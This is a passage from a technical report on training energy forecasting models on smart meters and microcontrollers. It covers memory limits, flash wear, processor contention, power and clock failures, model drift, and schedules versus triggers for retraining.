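| Recomputing activations in blocks of 8 time steps | 9 KB | 70 KB | 79 KB | About a third more calculation |
| Plain gradient descent instead of Adam | 9 KB | 35 KB | 44 KB | Usually more training steps, and more care with settings |

When a device trains on one sequence at a time and updates the parameters after each, the updates are more erratic. It can avoid this by summing the gradients of 16 sequences before each update, which takes no extra memory. Switching to 32-bit numbers did not reduce accuracy in Huang's experiment.

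Recomputation, also known as activation checkpointing, saves memory but takes more time. The device discards some activations during the forward pass and calculates them again when the backward pass needs them (*MONET*, 2026). In the example, it keeps only the cell state and hidden state at the start of each 8-step block, then rebuilds one block at a time. Running the forward pass twice adds about a third to the computing time if the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass.

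After the first two changes, the 144 KB total would fit into 192 KB but leave only 48 KB for metering, communication and everything else. At 44 to 79 KB, training becomes plausible on a bare microcontroller. No one appears to have tried this on a working meter.

Partial updates save memory by leaving some parameters frozen. *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) used them to retrain an image model on a microcontroller with 320 KB of working memory. The researchers measured how much each layer contributed to accuracy when only that layer was trained, then searched for the best combination within the memory limit. Training only the selected layers cut memory use by a factor of 7 to 9 without losing accuracy. Applying each gradient as soon as it was computed, instead of storing them all first, cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 3.2.

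Together with other changes, this cut the requirement from 303 MB in the standard framework PyTorch to 141 KB. The two savings above explain a factor of roughly 17 to 29. The remaining factor of about 100 comes mostly from replacing a general-purpose framework with small compiled code and 8-bit numbers. Lin and colleagues ran most of their accuracy tests on graphics processors, after checking that they matched the microcontroller's accuracy.

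Training only the final layer would reduce the memory needed in the LSTM example to about 19 KB, hardly more than inference needs with 32-bit numbers, but Lin and colleagues found that this gave poor accuracy in their image models. Their method also fixes the set of trainable layers before the device goes into service, so if a household later buys a heat pump, the layers that would need to adapt may be frozen.

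Updating only the biases, the constants added in each layer, saves a lot of memory in ordinary layers because the device does not need to store their inputs. An LSTM saves much less because the device must still store its gate values for the backward pass.

*On-Device Training of Fully Quantized Deep Neural Networks on Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2024) proposes a more flexible approach, in which the device starts training with a large share of the gradients and uses fewer as the error falls. This mainly saves processing time.

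Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 takes a quarter of the space, but ordinary training works badly with 8-bit numbers. Lin and colleagues found that converting a model to 8 bits distorts the ratio between the size of its parameters and the size of their gradients, so some parts of the model learn much faster than others. They matched the accuracy of 32-bit training only after rescaling each gradient to undo the distortion.

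Another option is to avoid storing past activations. In *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026), a recurrent network for a small drone kept a running record of how each parameter had influenced its present state. The record took about 13.5 KB regardless of sequence length. This figure excludes the optimizer and does not reflect the extra computing time. It also depends on a design in which the recurrent units do not feed into one another. In the LSTM example, each of the 64 state values depends on all 4,352 recurrent parameters, so the same record would take about 1.1 MB in 32-bit numbers, 15 times as much as storing the activations of one sequence.

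### Simpler models

A model that needs little computation to train may be a better choice. Ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of the inputs and discourages large weights. A device can update it after each new reading without reprocessing old ones. In *From GPU to Microcontroller* (2026), ridge regression ran on an ESP32, a common low-cost microcontroller, to forecast road traffic at 12 horizons. The first training, on 12,257 readings, took 7.4 seconds, and each later forecast and update took 1.93 milliseconds. The program used 5 KB of temporary working memory and left more than 380 KB free.

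Huang's meter had a far more powerful processor but still needed up to two hours to train an LSTM on a similar number of readings. The other method was tested on traffic rather than electricity data, so the comparison shows only how little computation it needs. Someone would still have to test whether it forecasts a home's load or solar output well enough.

Lara Pinal, Das and Schlüter (2026) come closest to a field test in *A Low-Cost IoT Device for Environmental Monitoring and Embedded Solar Forecasting*. Their device is a weatherproof sensor box that costs about $65 and has an ESP32 with 520 KB of working memory. It forecasts the voltage of a small solar panel rather than the output of a rooftop system, and it is not grid equipment. They rejected an LSTM as too demanding to train and chose an ordinary neural network with 3,011 parameters that takes up 11.8 KB.

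The network was trained on a PC, using 84 days of readings from a rooftop in Zapopan, Mexico. The device then ran on its own for 31 days and adjusted the network's parameters once a day, using only the latest 96 readings. Each new reading overwrites the oldest, so memory use stays constant however long the device runs. The device missed no readings in 115 days.

Over 28 days, the forecasts had an average daytime error of 0.30 volts, compared with 0.21 volts for a persistence baseline, which uses no model. In a separate comparison using the same May data, Lara Pinal and colleagues found that daily updates reduced the error from 0.514 to 0.489 volts, or about 5%, compared with leaving the same model unchanged. The updates were therefore feasible and slightly useful, but the persistence baseline was more accurate in this mostly clear, dry season.

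### Software, data and interrupted writes

Storage runs out first because of software. On Huang's meter, the models were tiny, but the standard training frameworks did not fit. Engineers can solve this by working out the training calculations in advance on a PC and sending the device only the finished program. Lin and colleagues built a tool that does this, and the whole traffic application on the ESP32, including its data, took up 285 KB. This approach is less flexible, because changing the model's structure then requires a firmware update.

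Limited storage can also leave a model with too little training data. Blunomy's *Smart meters replacement benchmark study* (2025), based on interviews with eight meter owners, reports that first-generation meters store up to 25 days of readings at Southern California Edison and up to 180 days at the Swedish utility Ellevio. Huang's team trained on about 127 days of data. At 15-minute intervals, 25 days would give only 2,400 readings, and a model trained on them in July would have no example of a winter evening. Its forecasts would look fine to an operator for weeks and then fail when the season changed.

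A new meter can easily store a full year of readings, but old meters are harder to change. *Meter Asset Management* (Buckland, Sridhar and Betlehem, 2025) describes the meters of AusNet, an electricity distributor in the Australian state of Victoria. Only those made since December 2018 can switch from recording every 30 minutes to every 5, which makes the older ones poor candidates for training. If regulators required 5-minute recording for all customers, AusNet would have to replace more than 600,000 meters. Buckland and colleagues attribute the limits of older models to memory, other hardware and firmware, and some manufacturers no longer support them.

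Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but to save a new model over old data, a device must first erase a whole block. If the power fails after the erase and before the write, both the old and new data are lost. Electrical Review's *The hidden killer of smart meter accuracy* warns that a meter interrupted in this way may not restart and will need a visit from a technician. The article describes the mechanism but no actual case.

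To protect against power failure during an update, devices usually write the new model to an empty area, verify it with a checksum (a short number calculated from the data and used to detect changes), and only then switch to it. If the power fails at any point, at least one complete model remains. This requires space for two copies, which is easy to find for a 35 KB model but not for a 1 MB model on a microcontroller with 1 MB of flash. Keeping the old copy also lets the utility return to it later.

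### Flash wear

Each erasure damages flash cells slightly, so a block survives only a limited number of program-erase cycles. Suppose a meter with 478 MB of free flash, like Huang's, saves a 1 MB model every hour for 15 years:

$$1 \text{ MB} \times 24 \times 365 \times 15 \approx 131 \text{ GB} \qquad\qquad \frac{131 \text{ GB}}{478 \text{ MB}} \approx 275 \text{ full writes}$$

The best-documented figure for flash memory endurance comes from cars. The *ODI Resume* (2024) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, closed an investigation into the touchscreen computers of older Tesla cars. Their 8 GB flash chips had an expected life of about 3,000 cycles and used 1.4 cycles a day, so they would last only five to six years. When a chip wore out, the screen failed and the driver lost the rear-view camera. Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that all units would inevitably fail. Tesla's *Part 573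 Safety Recall Report* (2021) covered 134,951 recalled cars and estimated that all of them had the defect. Over-the-air updates were not enough, and Tesla had to replace the hardware.

A total of 275 full writes would use up only 9% of the flash chip's 3,000-cycle life. But flash memory writes more data internally than a program sends to it, because the device has to copy any current data out of a block before erasing the block. Electronic Design's *Ensuring Smart-Meter Accuracy with Flash-Optimized Embedded File Systems* calls this write amplification and considers it especially harmful in meters because they write so often. Logic, a company that sells software tools for such devices, gives an example in which 1 KB of data becomes 8 KB or more in the flash. A factor of eight would turn 275 full writes into 2,200, or 73% of the 3,000 cycles, before counting the meter's other work.

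The calculation also assumes that the device spreads its writes over the whole 478 MB. If the partition is nearly full and the hourly writes all go to the same 10 MB, each block goes through 876 cycles a year and reaches 3,000 in under three and a half years, even without write amplification. A simple microcontroller that saves its model to the same place every hour would reach 3,000 cycles in 125 days.

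The simplest remedy is to save less often. A 1 MB model saved once a night needs about 11 full writes in 15 years, and the 35 KB LSTM from the memory example would need less than one. Between saves, the meter can keep newer versions in working memory, but a power cut could erase up to a day's training. Software that spreads wear evenly also helps, but it can't create free space on a partition full of other data.

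Flash wear is already a problem in meters that do no training. AusNet's *Business case* (2025) reports memory errors in about 1,500 different meters a month, mostly the oldest, in a fleet of 847,000. The company blames repeated writing, including the daily recording of power-quality data, and dips in the meter's internal voltage. It expects the error rate to double with every 1,000 rewrite cycles, or every three years in service. The meters' software can avoid damaged areas for a while, but eventually the errors become more frequent and the meter fails. AusNet proposes to replace each meter three years after its first recorded memory error.

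A thousand cycles in three years is about 330 a year. Under the assumptions above, saving a 1 MB model every hour would add about 18 cycles a year, or about 150 with eightfold write amplification. Hourly saving could therefore increase the wear on such a meter by 6% to 45%. This is a rough estimate, since AusNet's meters are a different type from Huang's.

AusNet wrote the business case to obtain money for new meters, and it extrapolated its steep forecast from a short record. Other fleets have had different problems. The utilities that Blunomy interviewed most often named clock batteries, capacitors and displays as the parts that fail, and none reported a problem with measurement accuracy. Failure rates do rise with age, however. At Hydro One in Ontario, they rose from about 2% of the fleet in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Poorly designed training software could plausibly shorten a meter's life by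 wearing out its flash memory, but flash wear does not seem to be the main cause of failure in existing meters.

### Competing for the processor

A long training run on a meter competes for processor time with tasks that have deadlines, such as sampling, answering the utility and relaying messages for neighbouring meters. If training delays these tasks, the first symptom is likely to be missing readings, late messages or a device that drops off the network at the same time every night.

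Utilities can tolerate very few lost readings. In Victoria, AusNet must deliver at least 99.9% of actual readings to retailers within 10 business days, so at most about 840 of its meters can have data problems on any given day. Ordinary faults and maintenance already affect about 0.05% of readings, equivalent to some 420 meters. If training caused one more meter in 2,000 to lose its readings, AusNet would have no margin left.

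On a Linux meter, engineers can give training the lowest priority and confine it to one processor core, although training then takes longer. They can also start it at different times in different meters, so that a neighbourhood's meters do not all slow down at once. Huang's experiment does not show how well these measures work on a real meter.

A small microcontroller often has a single main program that runs its tasks one after another. Most of these devices also have a watchdog, a timer that restarts the device unless the program resets it every few seconds. The watchdog is there to recover from frozen software, but it also restarts the device when a long calculation delays the reset. If the watchdog allows two seconds and the ridge regression from the traffic experiment needs 7.4 seconds for its first training, the device restarts every time it tries to train, and the utility sees the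 meter repeatedly go offline and come back.

Dividing training into short pieces and returning to other tasks after each one can keep the watchdog timer from resetting the device. This makes the program more complicated, because it has to keep its place between pieces. Switching the watchdog off during training is easier, but it removes the protection while the device is running its most demanding code. This example is inferred from how watchdog timers work, not taken from a documented meter failure.

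Heat makes long calculations riskier. A processor that slows down to cool itself will also take longer to train a model than it did on a bench. The sensor box in Zapopan reached 53°C inside its enclosure, mostly from sunshine, and a processor under full load would add more heat. The temperature exceeded 45°C only between 11:00 and 17:00 and stayed below 23°C at night, so training at night is an obvious precaution. AusNet's meters already raise an alarm when their internal temperature is too high.

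### Numbers that overflow or change unnoticed

Some failures corrupt a model's parameters without stopping the program. In recurrent networks, gradients can grow at each step back through time until they exceed the largest value the number format can hold. They then become infinity or "not a number", and one such value in an update can spread to every parameter. All later forecasts are then invalid, or a flat line if the software replaces invalid values with zero.

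To prevent this, the image classifier's training program checks for invalid values after each backward pass and limits every gradient to between −100 and 100. It also limits the parameters to between −10 and 10. These checks take little time, but the limits suit that network, and a limit that is too tight slows learning without warning.

Electrical interference, radiation and worn flash cells can also change bits in memory. The damage depends on which bit flips. A parameter of 0.5 in 32-bit format changes by less than a ten-millionth if its last bit flips, but becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the highest bit of its exponent flips. A checksum catches either error when the device loads a stored model, but it can't protect parameters during training, when they are supposed to change. Comparing the finished model's forecasts with a few recent readings is a better safeguard there, since it would expose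 at least the large errors. The memory errors at AusNet involve stored meter data, and evidence that such errors have damaged a trained model in a meter is lacking.

### Power cuts, clocks and failed updates

A mains-powered meter loses power in every outage, along with any training in progress. The lost training matters little if the previous model is saved in flash. If a village had one outage a day at a random time, the slowest training run on Huang's meter, which takes just under two hours, would still finish about 92% of the time. After a failed run, the meter could try again the next night.

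Saving progress during training is possible but rarely worthwhile. The run passes over the data 50 times, so saving after every pass would limit the work lost in an interruption to about two and a half minutes. Including Adam's averages, these saves would write about 5 MB a night. Over 15 years, that is about 60 full writes of the 478 MB partition, more than five times as many as saving a 1 MB model nightly.

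Outages do more lasting damage when they make a meter lose track of time. A small battery runs the meter's clock while the power is off, and AusNet puts the battery's service life at about 10 years. Once it is flat, the meter comes back from an outage with the wrong time. Southern California Edison told Blunomy that clock batteries accounted for more than half of its meter failures. Clock loss is therefore a far better documented threat to on-device training than flash wear, although machine learning doesn't cause it.

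The clock in the Mexican sensor box, for example, reset itself near the end of the trial, and for three days the daily peak in solar output appeared at about 05:00. Lara Pinal and colleagues noticed the error and excluded those days from their accuracy measurements. A meter that retrains on its own has nobody to exclude such data, so if the time of day is one of its model's inputs, the model will learn that solar output peaks before dawn.

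Huang's models use only the order of past readings, so a constant clock shift would not affect them, but an outage of unknown length would put readings taken hours apart next to each other. A sensible rule is to wait until the utility has corrected the clock and then discard every training example that spans the gap. If each example uses a day of past readings to forecast a day ahead, this removes about two days of examples.

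Battery trouble also led to the clearest case of a failed remote update, which involved water meters. The city of Plano, Texas, bought 87,000 meters that transmit their readings, under a contract that began in 2019, and expected them to last 20 years. *Plano hires more water meter readers after technical issues* (Love, 2025) reports that a battery problem appeared in 2023 and that the vendor's attempt to fix it disabled the transmitters of 73,000 meters. *Signal Failure*, a local news report, dates the update to November 2024 and quotes a council member confirming that it stopped the automatic readings. The city approved $765,000 for about 20 more field workers to help read the meters by hand for two years. GovTech's *Tech Issue Collapses Plano Water Meter System* mentions similar trouble in other cities with the same company's transmission technology. The company, Aclara, also plans to put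 AI into electricity meters.

The meters in Plano contained no AI, so the comparison with on-device training is an analogy. But a utility would deliver training software over the same kind of link, to devices that are just as hard to reach. If an update breaks a meter's radio, the utility can't send a correction remotely and has to visit the meter.

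## How models go stale and how often to retrain them

Every retraining run uses processor time that metering also needs, wears the flash memory a little and may be interrupted by a power cut. Utilities therefore have good reason to retrain a model only as often as drift requires. To find that frequency, engineers have to measure how fast an unchanged model's error grows and how much of that growth retraining removes. Researchers have done this for control areas, feeders and shops, though apparently not yet for meters in service.

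### When a model counts as stale

The direct test of whether drift has made a model stale is to compare it with a newly trained model of the same kind on the same days:

$$S(a) = E_{\text{old}}(a) - E_{\text{new}}$$

Here $E_{\text{old}}(a)$ is the average error of a model that finished training *a* days ago, and $E_{\text{new}}$ is the average error of a model trained on data up to the start of the test. The difference, *S*, is the excess error. If it is clearly above zero, the older model is stale. If both models do badly, the days were hard to forecast and retraining would not have helped.

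Even newly trained models often face days that are hard to forecast. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) trained new models every month in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, but errors on low-voltage feeders still rose in winter, when people use more electricity, and again around Christmas. An engineer who looked only at one model's January error might wrongly blame the model's age.

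Errors also vary by chance. Suppose a home's model has an average daily error of 0.30 kW, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.06 kW. The average over a week then has a standard error of 0.06/√7, or about 0.023 kW. A weekly average of 0.34 kW is less than two standard errors above normal and may be due to chance, while a four-week average of 0.34 kW is about three and a half above it. The evidence is somewhat weaker in practice, because a spell of bad weather makes errors on neighbouring days alike.

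A meter can't easily train a second model for comparison, but it can calculate a persistence baseline, which repeats recent readings, with very little computation. If the errors of the model and the baseline rise together, the days have become harder to forecast. If only the model's error rises, the model is probably stale, because the baseline adapts to a lasting change within days.

A change in the inputs alone does not make a model stale. Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, write the distinction in terms of probabilities, with *X* for the inputs, *Y* for the quantity to forecast and *t* for time:

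$$\text{input change: } P_t(X) \neq P_{t+1}(X), \quad P_t(Y|X) = P_{t+1}(Y|X) \qquad\qquad \text{drift: } P_t(Y|X) \neq P_{t+1}(Y|X)$$

A heatwave brings more hot hours, but if a home uses as much power at 35°C as it did last summer, the relation between temperature and load is the same. A model whose training data included hot days should still work, but one trained only on winter data will do badly because it has no hot days to learn from, even though nothing has drifted.

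Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that 190 of the 428 inputs in a set of 590,000 card payments shifted between the first and second half of the data, but fraud-detection models did not consistently become less accurate. An alarm that monitors only the inputs could have triggered many unnecessary retrainings.

The same event, such as a change of season, can be drift for one model and an input change for another. For a solar model whose inputs include weather and date, autumn only changes the input values. The models that Huang's team trained on a meter use only past output. Output 24 hours later tends to be slightly higher than today's in spring and slightly lower in autumn, so the change of season is a form of drift for these models.

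### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Abrupt drift happens when a household buys a car charger, a heat pump or solar panels. A home may draw 1 kW one evening and 8 kW the next. Retraining immediately helps little because most of the training data still predate the change. Huang's team trained on about 127 days of readings. Two weeks after a charger arrived, a training set of that length would contain 113 days from before the charger and 14 from after, and the model would forecast a load between the old and new levels.

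Pawar and colleagues dealt with this by discarding the old data. Their program divides the history into segments, each with similar statistics throughout, and penalizes each extra segment to avoid splitting the data at every fluctuation. It then trains a new model only on the data after the latest break. They tested this on hourly electricity data from 2018 to 2020 for an office building at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. A small neural network retrained in this way had a 44% lower mean absolute error (the average size of its errors) than one trained on the full history.

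That is a large gain, but it comes from one building in a period that includes 2020, when the pandemic emptied many offices. The comparison also covered only these two strategies, so training on the most recent few months might have worked as well. Discarding old data also leaves less to train on. Two weeks after a home adds a charger, its model would have only 1,344 quarter-hourly readings, all from one season.

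Gradual drift is more typical of feeders and regions, where many sudden changes in single homes add up to a slow trend. The growth of rooftop solar is the best-documented case. Geng and Gu (2025), in *SolarBoost*, describe the output of a region's rooftop panels as:

$$y_t = c_t \cdot f(x_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the output at time *t*, $c_t$ the installed capacity, and $f(x_t)$ the output per unit of capacity in weather $x_t$. Suppose a region's capacity grows by 2% a month and its panels produced 70 MW in clear midday sun when the model was trained. Six months later they produce about 79 MW in the same weather, and an unchanged model still forecasts 70 MW, 11% too low. An engineer can remove most of this error without retraining, by having the model forecast output per unit of capacity and multiplying by the current capacity.

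SolarBoost uses a refined version of this idea, which estimates how much capacity each small area contributes. It has been in service in a province of eastern China since October 2024, covering about 37 million kW of panels. It forecasts the next day's output at nine each morning, and the operators retrain it every week on central servers with all data since January 2020. Geng and Gu report that average accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.3%, so the error fell by about a seventh. They compared SolarBoost with the methods used before it, so the result does not show that weekly retraining was necessary.

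Recurring drift happens when an old pattern returns, as with seasons, weekends and holidays. Old data is worth keeping because last winter's readings are the best guide to this winter. The usual remedies are to train on at least a full year of data and to give the model the date, the day of the week and the holidays as inputs. A first-generation meter with only a few weeks of stored readings can't train on a full year, so it would have to retrain repeatedly to keep up with the seasons.

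### Monthly, yearly or never

Hertel's team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran the most relevant test of the retraining interval, the planned time between retrainings. They used two sets of hourly load data from the German state of Baden-Württemberg. One covers the whole area of the transmission operator TransnetBW from 2015 to 2025, and the other covers 200 low-voltage feeders from April 2023 to March 2025. Every hour, the models forecast the load for the next four days.

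The team's best model on these data was a Transformer, a neural network (unrelated to the electrical device) that weighs past readings by their relevance to the forecast. The team retrained it every month on all earlier data except the latest month, which they used to decide when to stop training. It was more accurate on both datasets than a copy trained only once a year. The team charted the gain but gave no figure for it in the text, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

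Drift may not be the only reason for the gain on the feeders, as some of it could come from having more data. The yearly model had less than 12 months of data, while the monthly model had almost two years by the end of the test. In the control area, another year adds only about a ninth to the existing nine years of data, so drift is a more likely explanation there.

Monthly retraining needed little computing time on a server. One training run for all 200 feeders took 94 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, so 12 runs a year come to about 19 hours, or less than six minutes per feeder. A utility that trains its models centrally could therefore justify monthly retraining even for a small gain. Its errors would be larger than in the benchmark, however, because Hertel and colleagues assumed that every reading arrives immediately, and they note that real readings may arrive hours or days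 late.

Kwak, Jung and Park measured the effect of retraining in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2027), a paper for a conference next February. They trained three models, left one copy of each unchanged and retrained another at fixed intervals, continuing from its existing parameters. The table shows the mean squared errors for 321 series of hourly consumption data and for readings taken every 15 minutes at an electricity transformer. The errors are comparable only within one dataset.

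| Data | Model | Never retrained | Fixed schedule | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | Linear (DLinear) | 0.1963 | 0.1957 | −0.3% |
| Electricity consumption | Transformer (iTransformer) | 0.1661 | 0.1646 | −0.9% |
| Electricity consumption | Convolutional (TimesNet) | 0.1731 | 0.1619 | −6.5% |
| Transformer readings | Linear (DLinear) | 0.3651 | 0.3606 | −1.2% |
| Transformer readings | Transformer (iTransformer) | 0.4852 | 0.4007 | −17% |
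| Transformer readings | Convolutional (TimesNet) | 0.5381 | 0.3980 | −26% |

The gain from retraining depended on the model far more than a general rule about intervals would suggest. On the transformer readings, retraining greatly improved the two neural networks, but the linear model that was never retrained was still more accurate than either. An engineer whose model needs frequent retraining should first check whether a simpler one needs less.

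Older evidence suggests that yearly retraining can be enough for a large system. A chapter in *Short-Term Load Forecasting by Artificial Intelligent Technologies* (2019), by Hong, Li and Fan, compares root mean square errors at four retraining intervals for a neural network and an autoregressive model, which forecasts from a weighted sum of past values.

| Retraining interval | Autoregressive, all days | Neural network, all days | Autoregressive, hot days | Neural network, hot days |
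|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.44% | 1.54% | 1.57% | 1.96% |
| 6 months | 1.44% | 1.56% | 1.57% | 1.97% |
| 12 months | 1.45% | 1.55% | 1.55% | 1.93% |
| 24 months | 1.78% | 2.07% | 2.26% | 3.11% |

The errors are practically the same for every retraining interval up to a year. Lengthening the interval from one year to two raised the overall error by 23% for the autoregressive model and by 34% for the neural network, although the chapter's text gives about 23% for both. On hot days, when the grid is often under most strain, the neural network's error rose by 61%. The test included no intervals between 12 and 24 months, so the error could have started to grow at any point in the second year.

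Errors of 1.5% are typical for the total load of a large system, where the habits of many customers average out. In the Karlsruhe benchmark, the best model's mean absolute error was 2.2% of average load for the control area but 19% for the feeders. The load of a single feeder or home can change much faster than a region's, so a yearly retraining interval that works for a region may not work for a meter.

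The largest study of retraining intervals, Zanotti's *Do global forecasting models require frequent retraining?* (2025), used retail sales data, with 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. For the daily data, he tested ten intervals from 7 to 364 days with up to ten types of model, each trained on all the series at once. Without any retraining during the test year, the point forecasts of most models lost less than 5% in accuracy, while forecasts of the range of likely values lost up to 5–6%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%.

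Zanotti attributes the small loss to the data, which had no marked trends or drift. The study is therefore good evidence that a model does not lose accuracy just by getting older, but it doesn't show how a model would perform on a feeder where heat pumps and solar panels are spreading.

Zanotti's second paper, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), is more worrying for on-device training. It compared shared models with two classical methods that fit a separate formula to each series. The classical methods' accuracy fell steadily as retraining became rarer, while the shared models held up. A meter that trains alone on one home's data is closer to the classical methods, since it has no other homes' data to steady its forecasts. Applying the result to meters is an inference, because the classical methods are much simpler than the neural networks that researchers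 have tried on meters.

Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, found that single-series models don't need to be fully rebuilt every time. Re-estimating only some parameters at some reviews took less computation and often gave similar or even better accuracy. Zanotti's second paper shows that retraining less often also makes forecasts steadier. Each retraining can change the forecast for a given day even if nothing has changed at the home, so a controller that plans a battery's charging from successive forecasts would keep revising its plan.

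### Pretrained general models

A pretrained general forecasting model needs no local training. Its developers train it once on a large collection of time series from many fields, and a utility then supplies recent readings to get a forecast. Hertel and colleagues tested one such model, Chronos-2, against models trained on the local data. The table gives mean absolute errors for forecasts of up to four days.

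| Model | Control area | 200 feeders |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | 355.3 MW | 5.51 kW |
| Boosted trees, retrained monthly | 186.0 MW | 3.49 kW |
| Chronos-2, no local training | 186.5 MW | 3.22 kW |
| Transformer, retrained monthly | 143.6 MW | 3.18 kW |

On the feeders, Chronos-2 was only about 1% behind the Transformer and ahead of all the other trained models. The Transformer was significantly better on 46% of the feeders and Chronos-2 on 20%, with no clear difference on the rest. Chronos-2 also led for the first six hours of the forecast. Its parameters never change, but it receives the latest readings with every request, so a lasting change at a feeder soon appears in its input. However, it needs a fairly long history. With one week of readings it barely beat the persistence baseline, but with a month it was almost as accurate as with 11 months.

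In the control area, its error was 30% higher than the Transformer's, largely because of holidays. It overestimated the load on Good Friday 2024, possibly because the previous holiday, 6 January, had fallen on a Saturday and had hardly affected demand. It also mispredicted the load for the long weekend after Ascension Day and the quiet week before Christmas. Adding long weekends and school holidays to its inputs reduced the error only from 186.5 to 180 MW. Recent readings help a model follow slow changes, but not patterns that occur once a year.

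Chronos-2 also needs too much computing power to run on a meter. It took 11 seconds to forecast all 200 feeders on a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, while the Transformer took less than a tenth of a second. A utility would have to run Chronos-2 on a server and send the forecasts to the devices. A four-day forecast of 96 hourly values is only 384 bytes, but each device would then depend on the communication link for every new forecast, a dependence that on-device models are meant to avoid.

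### Schedules against triggers

A device could retrain only when something seems to have changed, instead of on fixed dates. A rule that starts retraining this way is called a trigger. Dasari compared schedules and triggers in 3,933 simulated runs. The model was a linear classifier, which sorts cases into two groups, and each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One trigger fired when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other used ADWIN, a statistical test that compares the error in older and newer parts of a window.

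The table shows the share of correct answers after drift began, for a model tested on artificial data and kept frozen between retrainings. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Rule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN test | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrained | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

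Retraining on a fixed schedule clearly worked better than retraining at an error threshold under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, where the pattern switched back and forth every 1,000 steps, the error threshold did better by four percentage points, but after correction for multiple comparisons this difference could be due to chance. Fixed schedules also did better on average on two real datasets, one of network intrusions and one of loan defaults.

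The error threshold was too sensitive and triggered retraining in response to ordinary noise. In the runs with the shortest training delay, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. ADWIN was too insensitive and often missed gradual drift, because the error never jumped sharply enough to trigger it.

Much of the threshold's disadvantage comes from the cap on retrainings. A meter that can retrain any night would not run out of them, though each false alarm would still wear the flash memory and risk a bad update. The study also used no grid data. Dasari considered a set of wind-farm measurements but dropped it because it failed the checks for a usable test.

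Small continuous updates had the larger effect in the study. When Dasari adjusted the model slightly after every new example, every retraining rule performed about as well as never fully retraining. On the artificial data, the model without full retraining scored 0.774 with these updates and 0.505 without them. None of the 54 comparisons between rules showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. If this carried over to forecasting, a meter updated this way would not need a retraining interval.

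The ridge regression described earlier shows that even a microcontroller can run such updates, but daily updates improved the forecasts of the Mexican sensor box by only about 5%. Dasari assumed that the actual value is known immediately after each prediction, whereas for a day-ahead forecast it arrives 24 hours later. Continuous updating also lets faulty readings directly alter the model.

Kwak and colleagues found that retraining a model when its error is predicted to rise can work better than retraining on a schedule. Their method, PILOT, waits until a forecast's whole period has passed, calculates the error, and compares it with the errors of recent forecasts. A small neural network, trained beforehand on the model's error history, then estimates whether the error is about to rise. If the estimate is well above its usual level and at least 100 hours have passed since the last retraining,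 the model retrains.

Across eight datasets, the retraining trigger PILOT had a better average rank than fixed schedules, ADWIN and three other triggers for all three models, though its lead over the fixed schedule was not statistically significant for the convolutional model. On the electricity consumption data, PILOT did slightly better than the fixed schedule with the two neural networks and slightly worse with the linear model. For the linear model, PILOT's error was 0.1962 with about 32 retrainings, compared with 0.1957 for the fixed schedule with 25.

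In a further test, the team spaced the same number of retrainings evenly, which gave worse results than no retraining on four of the eight datasets. That result needs caution because, on one of the transformer datasets, evenly spaced retraining had an error of 0.5619 in this test, while a fixed schedule with almost the same number of retrainings had an error of 0.4514 in the main comparison. Spacing alone can hardly explain the gap, so the two tests probably differed in some other setting.

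### Training time and late scores

A schedule also has to leave enough time for training. In Dasari's simulations, a device could not start a new run while another was in progress. With a run every 500 steps and a delay of 520 steps for training and installation, every second run dropped out, and 20 planned retrainings became about 10. This result does not depend on the type of model. If *L* is the time needed for training and installation and *T* the planned interval, the real interval is:

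$$T_{\text{real}} = T \times \left\lceil \frac{L}{T} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. The slowest training run on Huang's meter took 7,043 seconds, or 1 hour and 57 minutes. If every run took that long on an hourly schedule, a run that started at midnight would end at 01:57, so the meter would miss the 01:00 start and begin again at 02:00. It would complete 12 runs a day instead of 24 and spend 98% of the time training.

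With 32-bit numbers, the same run took 3,074 seconds, which leaves less than nine minutes to spare in an hour. If the meter's other work slowed training by more than 17%, the run would take over an hour and the number of completed runs would drop by half. An operator would still see the normal schedule in the settings, but the model would often be an hour older than it should be.

Even if retraining finishes in time, a day-ahead forecast can't be scored until a day later. A new model takes 24 hours to make its first day of forecasts, and the last of them can be scored only after 48 hours. With hourly retraining, each model would make four forecasts before it was replaced, and 24 newer models would have been in use by the time its first forecast was scored.

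The delay postpones the check on a new model but not its training, because each new reading completes a training example, with yesterday's readings as the input and the new reading as the answer. Engineers would want at least a week of scores, because weekdays and weekends differ, and the last forecast of that week is scored on the eighth day. Retraining more often than about every eight days therefore replaces a day-ahead model before anybody has properly judged it.

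### Choosing an interval

The right interval balances the cost of a stale model against the cost of updating it. Suppose that the excess error grows by *g* kilowatts a day after each training, that each kilowatt of excess error costs *v* dollars a day, and that each update costs *C* dollars. Over an interval of *T* days, the excess error averages *gT*/2, so the daily cost is:

$$K(T) = \frac{v\,g\,T}{2} + \frac{C}{T}$$

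The cost is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval:

$$T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{v\,g}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a feeder's excess error grows by 0.002 kW a day, or 0.06 kW in a month, which is about 2% of the Transformer's error in the Karlsruhe benchmark. Each kilowatt of excess error costs $0.50 a day, and each update costs $3, including testing. The lowest-cost interval between updates is then √6,000, or about 77 days.

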